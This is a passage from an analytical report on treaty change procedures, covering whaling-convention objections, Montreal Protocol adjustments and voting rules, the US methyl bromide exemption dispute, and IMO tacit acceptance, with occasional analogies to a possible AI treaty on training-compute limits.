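| Objection | 27,702 | Norway 16,127; Soviet Union 6,056; Japan 5,519 |
| Scientific permit | 18,557 | Japan 17,637; Iceland 562; Norway 289; South Korea 69 |
| Reservation | 1,454 | Iceland |
| Outside the convention | 1,136 | Japan, from July 2019 |

More than half of these 48,849 whales were killed under objections. The case that objections made the moratorium ineffective looks even stronger for the first years. The three objecting states took 97% of the 6,361 whales killed in the 1986 coastal seasons and the Antarctic season that followed, and Iceland and South Korea took the rest under scientific permits. The moratorium did not apply to catches made under objections or scientific permits.

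This comparison slightly understates the moratorium's effect, because the figures leave out states that obeyed it and stopped whaling. Peru withdrew its objection and Brazil never made one, and the table shows no whaling by either. South Korea took 69 whales under permits in 1986 and then ended its programme.

The bigger problem for the claim is that the annual total then fell by about 95% in two years, to 348 in 1988. The convention can't have forced this fall, since it left all three objectors free to continue. American pressure probably explains much of it, but the moratorium contributed to that pressure. US law penalized countries for undermining an international conservation programme, and the zero limits gave Washington a clear standard to hold them to. An objection freed a state from the legal duty to observe those limits, but it didn't make other governments accept the state's whaling.

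Catches later rose again but stayed far below their old level. They reached 1,921 in 2005, mainly because Japan expanded its permit whaling, and had fallen to 999 by 2022. For 2026, the Norwegian and Icelandic catches and Japan's full authorization total 923.

The decline in whaling had causes other than the moratorium. Whalers killed about 700,000 whales in the 1960s, based on EIA's estimates, but the commission had banned several of the largest hunts before 1982, partly because whalers had run out of whales to catch. Demand has also collapsed. Japan consumed about 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now consumes roughly 5,000, according to WAMC. Norway's catch is about a quarter of what its government allows, so a binding quota could be much lower than the present one without reducing the catch.

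All these figures depend on what governments report. Soviet files that came to light in 1994 showed that the government had systematically hidden large catches in earlier decades. When a state objects openly, other members can at least see what it is doing.

### Did the right to object keep Norway in?

Norway kept its objection and stayed, while Japan gave up its objection and later left. Japan stayed for 31 years after the last part of its objection ended, so losing the objection did not by itself drive it out.

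For most of those years, though, Japan used scientific permits as a substitute. The permits let it keep catching whales and selling the meat, but they could never allow an openly commercial hunt, and their legal basis was weaker after 2014. A better inference is that a state determined to hunt will stay in the treaty as long as it has some tolerable way to hunt under it.

Iceland fits this version better than Japan does, because we can compare its behavior with and without an opt-out. It left when it had none, rejoined once it could do so with one, and has stayed since. Peru, Brazil and South Korea also fit. They had no opt-out and remained members, presumably because none of them wanted to continue whaling enough to leave.

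But there are other explanations for Japan's exit, and they are hard to separate with so few cases.

- **American leverage.** Japan did not freely choose to give up its objection. It depended on fishing in US waters and gave way, while Norway resumed whaling in 1993 and found that certification had no real cost. This explains why the two states ended up with different legal positions, but the leverage had long since faded by 2019.
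- **The court ruling.** The 2014 judgment made permit whaling riskier and more embarrassing. Yet Japan went back to the Antarctic for the 2015/16 season and stayed in the commission until the middle of 2019, so the judgment can't be the whole explanation.
- **Domestic politics.** Japan's government supported whaling with public money, and its coastal towns wanted a commercial hunt. Leaving let it satisfy those towns and drop the distant Antarctic expeditions at the same time.
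- **Where each state hunts.** Norway's commercial hunt takes place in the north-east Atlantic, and its objections cover the stock it wants. Japan's permit whaling extended to the Antarctic, where it faced the most opposition. Once Japan was prepared to hunt only in its own waters, the commission had little left to offer it.

I think the last two explanations account for the timing better than the loss of the objection does. The 2018 vote showed Japan that it had no prospect of getting a commercial quota as a member of the International Whaling Commission. But if Japan had kept its objection, it could have hunted commercially off its own coast as a member without needing anyone's vote, as Norway does. That is the best reason to think the objection would have kept Japan in, although a Japanese government under less American pressure in the 1980s might have differed in other ways too.

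It is just as uncertain what Norway would have done if the commission had tried to bind it. By 1992 Norway had helped to found a rival organization, so it had an alternative to the commission. But it also suspended commercial whaling for five years when it was legally free to continue, which suggests that it might have tolerated a binding ban for a while before leaving.

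## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

Norway could keep whaling under its objection, but a party to the Montreal Protocol cannot exempt itself by objecting when the other parties adjust the limits on a chemical the protocol already controls.

The protocol limits a party's production and consumption of listed chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The original 1987 list had two groups, the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans and the halons used in fire extinguishers. Some chemicals destroy more ozone than others, so a party multiplies the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential, a figure given in the annexes. The limits apply to these weighted totals. Article 5 gives developing countries that use little of the chemicals per head more time to comply, and the treaty calls them Article 5 parties.

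### From assessment to binding rule

The procedure begins with expert panels, which the parties must convene under *Article 6*, published online by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The panels have a year to report. The parties must assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and must convene the panels at least a year before each assessment.

The first four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, started work early, in October 1988. By July 1989 they had draft conclusions, including the scientific finding that the ozone layer would probably go on thinning even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits.

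Article 2(9) requires adjustments to be "based on" these assessments but doesn't oblige the parties to follow experts' or officials' advice. UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) recommended ending 95% of production and consumption of the controlled chemicals by 2000 and the rest by 2005. The following year the parties went further and set 2000 as the end date for all the CFCs and halons then listed, except for essential uses of halons.

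The secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. For the London meeting of June 1990, the deadline was the end of December 1989. Because the secretariat also needed time for translation, the executive director wanted a working group to finish the proposals at a session that closed on 5 September.

At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only if those efforts fail. An adjustment then needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and it must also meet a second condition, which the parties changed in 1990.

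The UN Secretary-General handles the last steps as the protocol's depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's text and notifies its members of changes. The decision binds all parties six months after the Secretary-General circulates it, unless the decision sets another date. No government has to ratify it. The current wording, in UNEP's *Article 2*, has no period for objections and no exception for parties that voted against the decision.

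As under the whaling convention, the period runs from the notice. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and the depositary sent out the notice on 5 February 1996. According to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), most of the changes took effect on 5 August 1996. The change for methyl bromide, a pesticide, took effect on 1 January 1997 because the parties had set that date in their decision.

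An adjustment therefore normally takes at least a year from the first circulation of a proposal to its entry into force. The London adjustments took almost two and a half years, including the panels' work. The procedure saves the time that ratification would take, but the parties still have to gather evidence and negotiate.

### The second condition on a vote

Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Parties that together accounted for more than half of consumption could therefore block any adjustment, however few they were. They could do so by abstaining or staying away, because the total included the consumption of parties that didn't vote.

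The drafters used a similar test to protect the original treaty's largest cut, which would halve CFC consumption. According to the text reproduced in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Here the weighting favoured the stricter outcome, since parties with slightly more than a third of consumption could keep the cut in place.

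The London Amendment, whose text is in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced the consumption test for adjustments. The two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting. Developing countries consumed too little to have much influence under the old test, but under the new one they can block an adjustment if at least half of those voting oppose it.

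In August 1992 the protocol had 83 parties, including the European Economic Community. UNEP classed 44 of them, some provisionally, as Article 5 parties, which left 39 others. If each had cast one vote, an adjustment would have needed 56 votes, including at least 23 from the Article 5 parties and 20 from the others. Under a plain two-thirds rule, blocking a proposal would have taken 28 votes. Under the new rule, 20 of the 39 other parties could have blocked it, even if the remaining 63 parties were in favour, and so could 22 of the 44 Article 5 parties.

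The amended rule gives every country within a group the same weight, so one with a huge chemical industry counts for as much as Liechtenstein and needs allies to block an adjustment. The United States and China would probably ask for something closer to the 1987 rule in an AI agency, with computing power in place of chemical consumption.

The new voting rule was part of an amendment, so it bound only the parties that ratified it, and for a time the protocol had two voting rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints both in the same sentence, with the old one in brackets. If the parties had held a contested vote in those years, they would first have had to settle which rule applied.

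### Where adjustments stop and amendments begin

Under the original text, the parties could adjust the ozone-depleting potentials in the annexes and the scope, amount and timing of limits on the controlled chemicals. To add or remove a controlled chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. For this, Article 2(10) refers them to the amendment procedure in the protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (not the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). UNEP's 1989 note also treated changes to the rules on reporting and on trade with non-parties as matters for amendment.

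The 1987 text was less clear about new chemicals. It referred the parties to the amendment procedure, but added that a decision to list a chemical would "become effective" if two thirds of the parties voting accepted it. A government could have read that sentence as allowing the parties to list new chemicals by vote alone, and the London Amendment deleted it.

The parties can use adjustment to change the controls on chemicals the protocol already lists, but they need an amendment to add a chemical. The cost of a change has little bearing on which procedure applies. The parties could turn a 50% cut in CFCs into a total ban by adjustment, yet they would need an amendment to list a solvent that hardly anyone makes. The Council of Europe's advice to use shortcuts only for minor changes would have ruled out adopting the ban this way. By joining, a state accepts that the protocol should control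 certain chemicals, and it lets the other parties help decide how strictly. The same rule in an AI treaty would let the parties vote to lower an existing training-compute threshold by any amount, but they would need an amendment to regulate a kind of activity the treaty didn't cover.

An amendment can also widen the use of adjustments. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties amended the protocol to control methyl bromide and the HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs. They left the limits for developing countries to a later decision under article 2(9), which they made in 1995. Developing countries would freeze their HCFC consumption in 2016 and end it by 2040, and would freeze methyl bromide in 2002. A developing country that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment therefore received its first limits on these chemicals through an adjustment.

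The parties can adjust ozone-depleting potentials, and sometimes this only corrects a scientific error. In 1995 they lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. Methyl bromide is the only chemical in its annex, and each party's limit is a percentage of its own past consumption, so the change reduced the limit and the measured consumption equally and left the permitted tonnage the same. But where several chemicals share one limit, raising the figure for one of them makes each tonne of it use up more of the allowance, which hurts the parties that depend most on that chemical.

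### Both procedures at once: London, 1990

On 29 June 1990, governments at the London meeting adopted both a package of adjustments and an amendment, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two procedures. The following table draws on the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992).

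| | Adjustments | London Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | The CFCs and halons already listed | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| End date, before extra time for developing countries | 2000 | 2000, or 2005 for methyl chloroform |
| Entry into force | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |
| Time since adoption | Just over 8 months | Just over 25 months |
| Parties bound on 14 August 1992 | All 83 | 31 |

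In August 1992, 52 parties were bound by the new timetable for CFCs and halons but had no obligation under the protocol to stop using carbon tetrachloride. The gap then narrowed quickly, and by the end of July 1993, 65 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Requiring ratification seems to have delayed acceptance more than it led to lasting refusal, whereas some states have never accepted the Stockholm Convention's new listings.

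The comparison isn't entirely fair to the amendment. Besides adding chemicals, it set up a fund to help developing countries comply, and a parliament may reasonably take longer over a new financial commitment. The delay also made little practical difference. The first limits on the new chemicals began in January 1993, five months after the amendment took effect, and the first of the new CFC cuts was not due until 1995.

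The extra speed mattered more after Copenhagen, where the parties adjusted the controls again in November 1992. The changes took effect on 22 September 1993. From 1 January 1994, just over three months later, developed countries had to cut CFCs by 75% from their 1986 level and end halons, apart from agreed essential uses. They had to end CFCs by 1996 instead of 2000. Given how slowly parties had ratified the London amendment, another amendment could hardly have bound them all by those dates.

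At the same meeting, the parties brought forward the phase-out date for the ten CFCs that the London Amendment had added. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding on all parties, but a party that had not ratified that amendment had no limit on these chemicals to adjust, so the earlier date presumably did not apply to it until it ratified. An adjustment to a chemical added by amendment therefore binds only the parties that have ratified that amendment.

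### The HCFC cap of 1995

The 1995 change to the HCFC cap is a good example of what an adjustment requires of a party, because the parties changed a single number. The Copenhagen Amendment capped developed countries' HCFC consumption from 1996. A cap based only on past HCFC consumption would have left them little room to use HCFCs in place of CFCs, so the drafters added an allowance. The cap was the sum of two amounts:

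- the party's HCFC consumption in 1989, and
- 3.1% of its CFC consumption in 1989.

In December 1995 the parties lowered the figure from 3.1% to 2.8% of past CFC consumption. All amounts are weighted by ozone-depleting potential.

Suppose a country consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 1989. Its original cap was 3,100 + 2,000 = 5,100 weighted tonnes a year. The adjustment lowered the cap by 300 weighted tonnes, or about 6%, to 2,800 + 2,000 = 4,800. The most common HCFC, HCFC-22, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, so 300 weighted tonnes correspond to about 5,450 actual tonnes of it.

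A country that had used no HCFCs in 1989 lost almost 10% of its cap, because its cap consisted entirely of the allowance. Countries that had already used a lot of HCFCs lost a much smaller share.

The adjustment also lowered every later limit, because the parties had defined the next steps as percentages of the cap. The *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* from SARDC, a research centre in southern Africa, lists these steps as cuts of 35% by 2004, 65% by 2010 and 90% by 2015. The country in the example would have had a limit of 3,120 weighted tonnes instead of 3,315 in 2004, and 480 instead of 510 in 2015.

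A developed country that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment had to keep its yearly consumption within the lower cap, whether or not it agreed with the change. If it was already below 4,800 tonnes, it only had to stay there. Otherwise it had to reduce imports or production for its own market. Production for export did not count, because the definition of consumption subtracts exports.

The cap applied from 1 January 1996, but the lower figure took effect on 5 August, more than halfway through the first year. It is unclear from the depositary's notice which figure governed that year's total. An AI agency could avoid this problem by starting new limits only at the beginning of a reporting period.

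### Later adjustments

The parties adjusted the controls at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. In 1995, besides changing the HCFC cap, they agreed that developed countries would end methyl bromide by 2010. The four later rounds made these main changes:

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1997 | End date for methyl bromide moved from 2010 to 2005 in developed countries and set at 2015 in developing ones |
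| 1999 | End dates for the extra production that the protocol allowed to supply developing countries: 2010 for CFCs and halons, 2015 for methyl bromide |
| 2007 | HCFC cut due by 2010 in developed countries raised from 65% to 75%; end date in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030 |
| 2018 | More permitted uses for the small remaining amounts of HCFCs |

The texts of the 1997 and 1999 rounds are in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The earlier rounds had still let factories in developed countries make CFCs for developing countries after their home markets had closed. In the 1999 round, the parties reduced that production in steps to zero.

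In 2007 the parties set a small HCFC allowance for servicing existing equipment after the main end dates. It was 0.5% of the baseline for developed countries and an annual average of 2.5% for developing ones. According to UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*, they also promised to review the need for it, in 2015 for developed countries and in 2025 for developing ones.

The 2018 adjustments loosened the rules. The technology panel had reported that laboratories would still need HCFCs after 2020, when developed countries were due to reach zero. The parties responded by adding a clause for essential uses and letting countries apply the servicing allowance to fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacture and aerosols for treating burns. They adopted these changes on 9 November 2018, and according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), they took effect on 21 June 2019, about six months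 before the 2020 limit.

As under the whaling convention, an outvoted state can't stop the others from using a looser rule, but article 2(11) lets it keep its own stricter limits.

### What the Kigali Amendment made adjustable

In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties amended the protocol to cover HFCs, another group of substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not significantly deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The limits therefore weight each HFC by its global warming potential, which is the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as one tonne of the gas.

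The Kigali Amendment extended article 2(9) in two ways. It put HFCs on the list of controlled substances, so the parties can now adjust the HFC limits. It also let them adjust the global warming potentials of HFCs, HCFCs and CFCs. These figures affect who bears the cost, much as ozone-depleting potentials do.

*Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (Canada Treaty Series, 2019) makes developing countries' timetable for HFCs expressly "subject to any adjustments" under article 2(9), so those countries have notice that it can change. Most developed countries must reduce HFCs to 15% of their baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to 20% by 2045, but neither group faces a ban. The original limits on CFCs also stopped short of a ban, at a 50% cut, and the parties turned them into one three years later by adjustment. They could do the same with HFCs,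 and the ban would bind every party that had ratified the Kigali Amendment.

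## Why ozone adjustments have held

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can bind an outvoted state by adjustment, but they have apparently never done so. Kemp (2014) reports in *Framework for the Future* that the parties had passed all their decisions by consensus. His account covers every round of adjustments except the one in 2018, which loosened the rules and so gave nobody much reason to force a vote. Kemp relies on earlier publications rather than the reports of each meeting, so the evidence is good but not conclusive. If he is right, the power to bind a losing state is untested, and nobody knows how a powerful government would respond to losing such a vote.

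No party has permanently left either. The protocol had 198 parties in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and its parent convention has universal membership with the same number.

Russia probably came closest to refusing an adjustment when it missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, which the parties had set in 1992. But it asked for more time and did not claim that the adjustment left it free to continue. It stopped production at the end of 2000, after donor countries had helped pay to close its factories.

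### How an unused vote can affect a negotiation

Kemp thinks that a voting rule produces consensus more reliably than a rule requiring consensus, because it weakens the position of a lone opponent. When a change needs everyone's agreement, one state can refuse until it gets everything it wants, but a state that can be outvoted can expect only as much as the others will concede to avoid a vote. With the membership of August 1992, for example, 15 developed countries could not have blocked an adjustment. They would have done better to trade their support for a later deadline or an exemption than to vote no and lose.

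This is plausible, but the protocol's record doesn't prove it. In a sample of international institutions that Kemp cites, 79% practised consensus, while only 47% had it in their rules. Diplomats evidently prefer consensus even where they could vote, so the ozone negotiators might have sought it without any voting rule.

The parties also avoided a vote when they disagreed. In November 2003, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, they failed to settle four questions about the pesticide methyl bromide. One was whether to set further interim cuts, presumably for developing countries, which had until 2015 to stop using it. New cuts would have required an adjustment, so the parties could have voted on them as a last resort. They postponed the question instead, and adopted no adjustments between 1999 and 2007.

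A majority has its own reasons to avoid a vote, because a government that stays in a treaty after being overridden can still obstruct the others' business. Kemp describes how the 2012 UN climate conference ignored Russia's objections and declared an agreement. The next year, Russia blocked the agenda of one of the convention's subsidiary bodies for two weeks.

### What made the cuts easier to accept

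Developing countries had the most obvious reason to resist limits on chemicals that richer countries had used freely for decades. They got extra time to comply and could increase their use at first. Developed countries also pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory, through the Multilateral Fund. The 1990 London meeting that set up the fund also tightened the limits and gave developing countries a stronger vote.

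Article 5 also lets a developing country notify the secretariat that it has taken every practicable step but cannot meet its limits because funding or technology transfer has been inadequate. The parties consider the case at their next meeting, and until then they can't start non-compliance proceedings against the country. However, the country has to ask for relief and can't exempt itself.

The drafters gave industrial countries some flexibility too. Because the limits apply to weighted totals, a party can choose which chemicals in a group to cut first. The Ozone Secretariat's handbook reproduces clauses that let one party transfer part of its production allowance to another and let members of the European Economic Community meet their consumption limits jointly. A developed country could also add to its baseline the output of certain factories already under construction in September 1987.

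**Exemptions.** The CFC and halon bans apply except where the parties agree that a use is essential. Asthma inhalers were the main example for CFCs. A similar clause covers "critical uses" of methyl bromide. These exemptions partly serve the same purpose as an objection, because a government that can't accept the full ban can keep some of what it needs. But the other parties must approve both the use and the amount, whereas a whaling state decides for itself whether to object and how many whales to catch afterwards. An AI treaty could require the same approval for training runs above its compute threshold, which would prevent a government from issuing itself research permits, as Japan did for whaling.

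**Substitutes.** When governments negotiated the 1987 limits, American industry had no obvious replacement for CFCs and expected any replacement to be expensive. The parties started with a 50% cut and moved to a ban as substitutes appeared. Substitutes made it easier for an outvoted government to accept the decision, because its companies could go on selling refrigerators. They may also have turned some opponents into supporters, since a company that has developed a substitute gains from a ban on the older product. A state would find a limit on AI training harder to accept if it had no other way to get a comparable model.

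**Trade with non-parties.** Article 4 required the parties to ban imports of CFCs and halons from states outside the protocol from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The ban later extended to certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, though a party could opt out of that product list by objecting to it. The restrictions do not apply to trade with a non-party if the parties find that it is keeping to the limits. Since the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical also counts as a non-party for that chemical.

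These rules removed much of the benefit of staying out or leaving. A small country without its own CFC industry would lose its supply, and a producer would lose its export markets. But the pressure depends on how much the outsider needs the parties. A ban on selling AI chips to states outside an AI treaty could hurt most countries badly, but would hurt the United States far less, because its companies design most of the leading chips.

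Under the current wording of article 19, a party can give notice to withdraw once it has been bound by the first CFC limit for four years, and it leaves a year after giving notice. For a developed country that joined at the start, the first limit began on 1 July 1989, so it could not leave before July 1994. By then the adjusted rules had required it to cut its CFC consumption by 75%.

That lock has expired for the original members, which can now leave on a year's notice. Adjustments normally take effect in less than a year, so a state that gave notice as soon as it lost a vote would probably still be bound by the new rule for some months. But new cuts often start much later. The first tighter HCFC limit adopted in 2007 applied in 2010, which would have given a party that opposed it plenty of time to leave. A party that left would face the article 4 trade bans. It also could not rejoin with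 an opt-out, as Iceland did in the whaling commission, because article 18 forbids reservations.

### The methyl bromide dispute

Methyl bromide tested these arrangements on a leading state. Growers inject it into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and many American growers had no equally good replacement. The 1997 adjustment moved developed countries' end date to 2005 and required a 70% cut by 2003. The United States complied with the interim cut, as CBS News reported from the November 2003 meeting in Nairobi.

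It then asked for a large exemption from the ban. The fullest account of the request is in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In February 2003 the government requested about 10,000 tonnes for 2005, to cover sixteen uses. That was roughly 39% of American consumption in the baseline year, 1991, which was about 25,500 tonnes. The interim limit was 30%, so the exemption would have allowed consumption to rise when the ban began.

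Other governments objected, although several also wanted exemptions. The British government, which had also applied, told Parliament that methyl bromide "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004). At the Nairobi meeting, the parties could not agree on the requests or the conditions for granting them, and they called a special meeting for the following March.

UNEP's official report describes two rounds of informal consultations before the special meeting, in Buenos Aires and Montreal. The parties then settled on a "double cap", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) explains, which set one limit for use and another for production. For the United States it worked out like this:

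| United States, 2005 | Tonnes | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | About 10,000 | 39% |
| Approved critical uses | 8,942 | 35% |
| New production and imports within that amount | 7,659 | 30% |
| Remainder, to come from existing stocks | 1,283 | 5% |

The United States got nearly nine tenths of what it asked for, but the parties kept new supply at the level of the old interim limit. Both sides could defend the result at home. American growers could use more than 30% of the baseline, and other governments could say that production had not risen.

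The United States needed the other parties to agree because the ban would take effect in 2005 unless the parties approved an exemption. Continued deadlock would have left American growers with whatever they could get from existing stocks. If the protocol had allowed objections, the United States could have objected to the 1997 adjustment and decided later how much to use. But the critical-use clause was part of that adjustment, and the United States might not have joined the consensus on a ban without it.

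The requests continued for years. The parties approved exemptions for developed countries totaling about 14,750 tons for 2005 and just over 11,700 for 2006, according to Scoop's *Parties Move To Protect World's Vital Ozone Layer*. Governments nominated 8,151 tonnes for 2007, and the expert committee recommended 7,466. A minority of its members thought some of the American nominations were impossible to assess, according to a meeting report, *7th Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention*.

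The dispute ended gradually as growers adopted alternatives. American exemptions shrank almost every year, and the last, for 2016, covered about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of the 1991 baseline. Some use is still legal because the phase-out has never applied to fumigation for quarantine or before shipment.

The ban held, but it took more than a decade longer than the 1997 adjustment suggested. A critic could fairly say that the parties avoided a confrontation by giving the United States most of what it wanted. Still, the amounts came down, and the United States had to apply and submit its case to expert review each time, which Norway has never had to do for its whale catch.

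### What binds the United States in its own courts

An adjustment can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in an American court. This distinction mattered when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its rule putting the 2005 exemption into effect.

NRDC argued that the rule broke the parties' conditions for the exemption, which said that governments should take existing stocks into account and keep critical use to the feasible minimum. EPA had allowed all 7,659 tonnes of new supply, although American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the whole critical-use allocation. It had also let other users draw on those stocks, and had not rechecked whether 8,942 tonnes was the minimum. NRDC's expert estimated that the new supply would cause more than ten deaths and more than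 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the other conditions were only exhortations.

The D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the protocol in the United States. Breaking them would therefore not have made the rule unlawful, so the court did not decide whether EPA had met the conditions. The protocol provides only that the parties will decide which critical uses to permit. The court called this an "agreement to agree" and said that decisions made under it were political commitments, which other governments could enforce through negotiation.

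It compared the case to a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think they had changed American traffic law.

The court also worried that, if the parties' decisions were law, Congress would have raised a constitutional problem by handing lawmaking power to an international body, or by allowing changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. This delegation objection attracted most of the early attention, as Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted. But the court read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether such an arrangement would be unconstitutional. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), therefore treats these remarks as dicta, meaning comments that do not bind later courts.

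Adjustments are in a stronger legal position than exemption decisions. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", and both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The act also requires EPA to speed up its phase-out schedule when the parties change the protocol to cut a chemical faster. An adjustment therefore takes effect in the United States through a law Congress has already passed, followed by an EPA rule.

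This doesn't resolve the delegation objection. If the other parties outvoted the United States and EPA then imposed the new cut, a chemical company could argue that Congress had let foreign governments write American law. That argument is weaker when the United States has joined the consensus, as it apparently has for every adjustment so far.

Congress has also kept control when it cared enough about a chemical. In 1998 it told EPA to phase out methyl bromide on the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and no more strictly. If the parties had later voted for an earlier end date, the United States would have been bound internationally to meet it, but EPA would have needed new authority from Congress to enforce it.

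Later events have made it look less likely that adjustments take effect automatically in US law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable domestic law without legislation, even though the United States had undertaken to comply with it. In 2020, Congress wrote a timetable for HFCs into statute, and EPA can speed it up only in response to a petition. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment two years later. A stricter HFC adjustment would bind the United States internationally but would not by itself change the statutory timetable.

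### Did the leading producers simply want the cuts?

The main rival explanation for the protocol's record is that the states with the most to lose usually supported the adjustments. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. In 1990 Congress wrote its own end date of 2000 for most CFCs into the Clean Air Act, so American companies would have had to stop even if the London adjustments had failed. In 2007 the United States campaigned for the faster HCFC phase-out, along with the European Union, Argentina and Brazil.

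Powerful states' support for the cuts probably explains why ozone adjustments have held better than the voting rule does. A procedure that binds outvoted states is easy to accept if the most powerful states keep getting what they want. Methyl bromide also fits this explanation, because the United States was much less willing to accept the full cut and the parties gave it a large exemption.

But support from the leading producers is only part of the explanation. Without the procedure, each new cut in CFCs would have had to wait for ratification, as the London Amendment did. The procedure also gave companies that were closing CFC plants some assurance that factories in other member states would have to follow. It therefore seems to have been most useful for quickly binding other states to cuts that the leading states already wanted.

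An AI agency might also benefit from the adjustment procedure if the United States and China agreed on a lower training-compute threshold and wanted the other members bound without delay. The ozone record is much less reassuring about a vote against either country. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026 after coming to oppose it, but no ozone vote has ever given the country a comparable reason to leave the Montreal Protocol.

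## Silence counted as consent in shipping, aviation and health rules

A state that loses a vote under the ozone protocol can escape the new limit only by leaving the protocol. The main treaties on shipping, civil aviation and international health let a state avoid a new rule more easily, usually without giving reasons or getting permission. If the state does nothing, the other members treat it as having accepted the rule. The whaling convention works on the same principle but covers a small industry, while these three systems cover nearly every country and change their rules routinely.

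### How tacit acceptance works in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted this approach after ratification failed. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on ship safety. Each needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none ever got it. Governments had to put the changes into a new treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974.

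SOLAS and MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, both use tacit acceptance. An adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. IMO amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

The MARPOL procedure is in article 16, which a South African legal site reproduces in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986). A change to one of the technical annexes normally goes through these steps:

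1. The IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. An objection period of at least ten months begins. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise the change takes effect six months later for every party that has not opted out.

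The minimum is therefore 16 months from adoption. SOLAS, whose amendment article is in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, has nearly the same blocking shares but a longer objection period. States have two years to object unless the committee chooses another period of at least one year.

The tonnage test counts ships by flag, not by owner. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where foreign owners register ships, account for more than a third of the world's tonnage, so they have far more weight than the size of their economies would give them. An AI agency that counted computing power would similarly have to choose whether to credit a data centre to the country where it stands or to the country whose company owns it.

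A single objector stays free of the change but doesn't delay it for other states, whereas an objection under the whaling convention does. In 2015, for example, Finland wrote to the IMO about its national procedural requirements before a set of MARPOL changes was due to take effect. The University of Oregon's treaty record lists one objection, and the changes took effect on schedule in January 2016.

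A ship from an objecting state may still have to meet the new standard in the ports of states that accepted it. Under SOLAS, other governments need not recognize the objector's safety certificates on the matters covered by the change. MARPOL treats an objector as a non-party for that change, and article 5 requires parties to give non-parties' ships no more favourable treatment than their own.

Instead of objecting to a SOLAS change, a government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year after the change takes effect. Other governments must keep recognizing its certificates. The whaling procedure, by contrast, does not distinguish governments that need more time from those that oppose the change.

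MARPOL also lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts a change to an annex. The change then needs written acceptance from two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, and binds only the parties that accept it. Verdragenbank's *Protocol of 1997*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 110 parties to the MARPOL annex on air pollution. Suppose 60 of them accept a change in writing, 20 object and 30 do nothing, and tonnage isn't decisive. Under tacit acceptance the change binds 90 parties, because blocking it takes 37 objections and the 30 silent parties count as accepting. Under explicit acceptance it binds nobody, because it needs 74 acceptances and the silent parties don't count towards them.

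### The Net-Zero Framework
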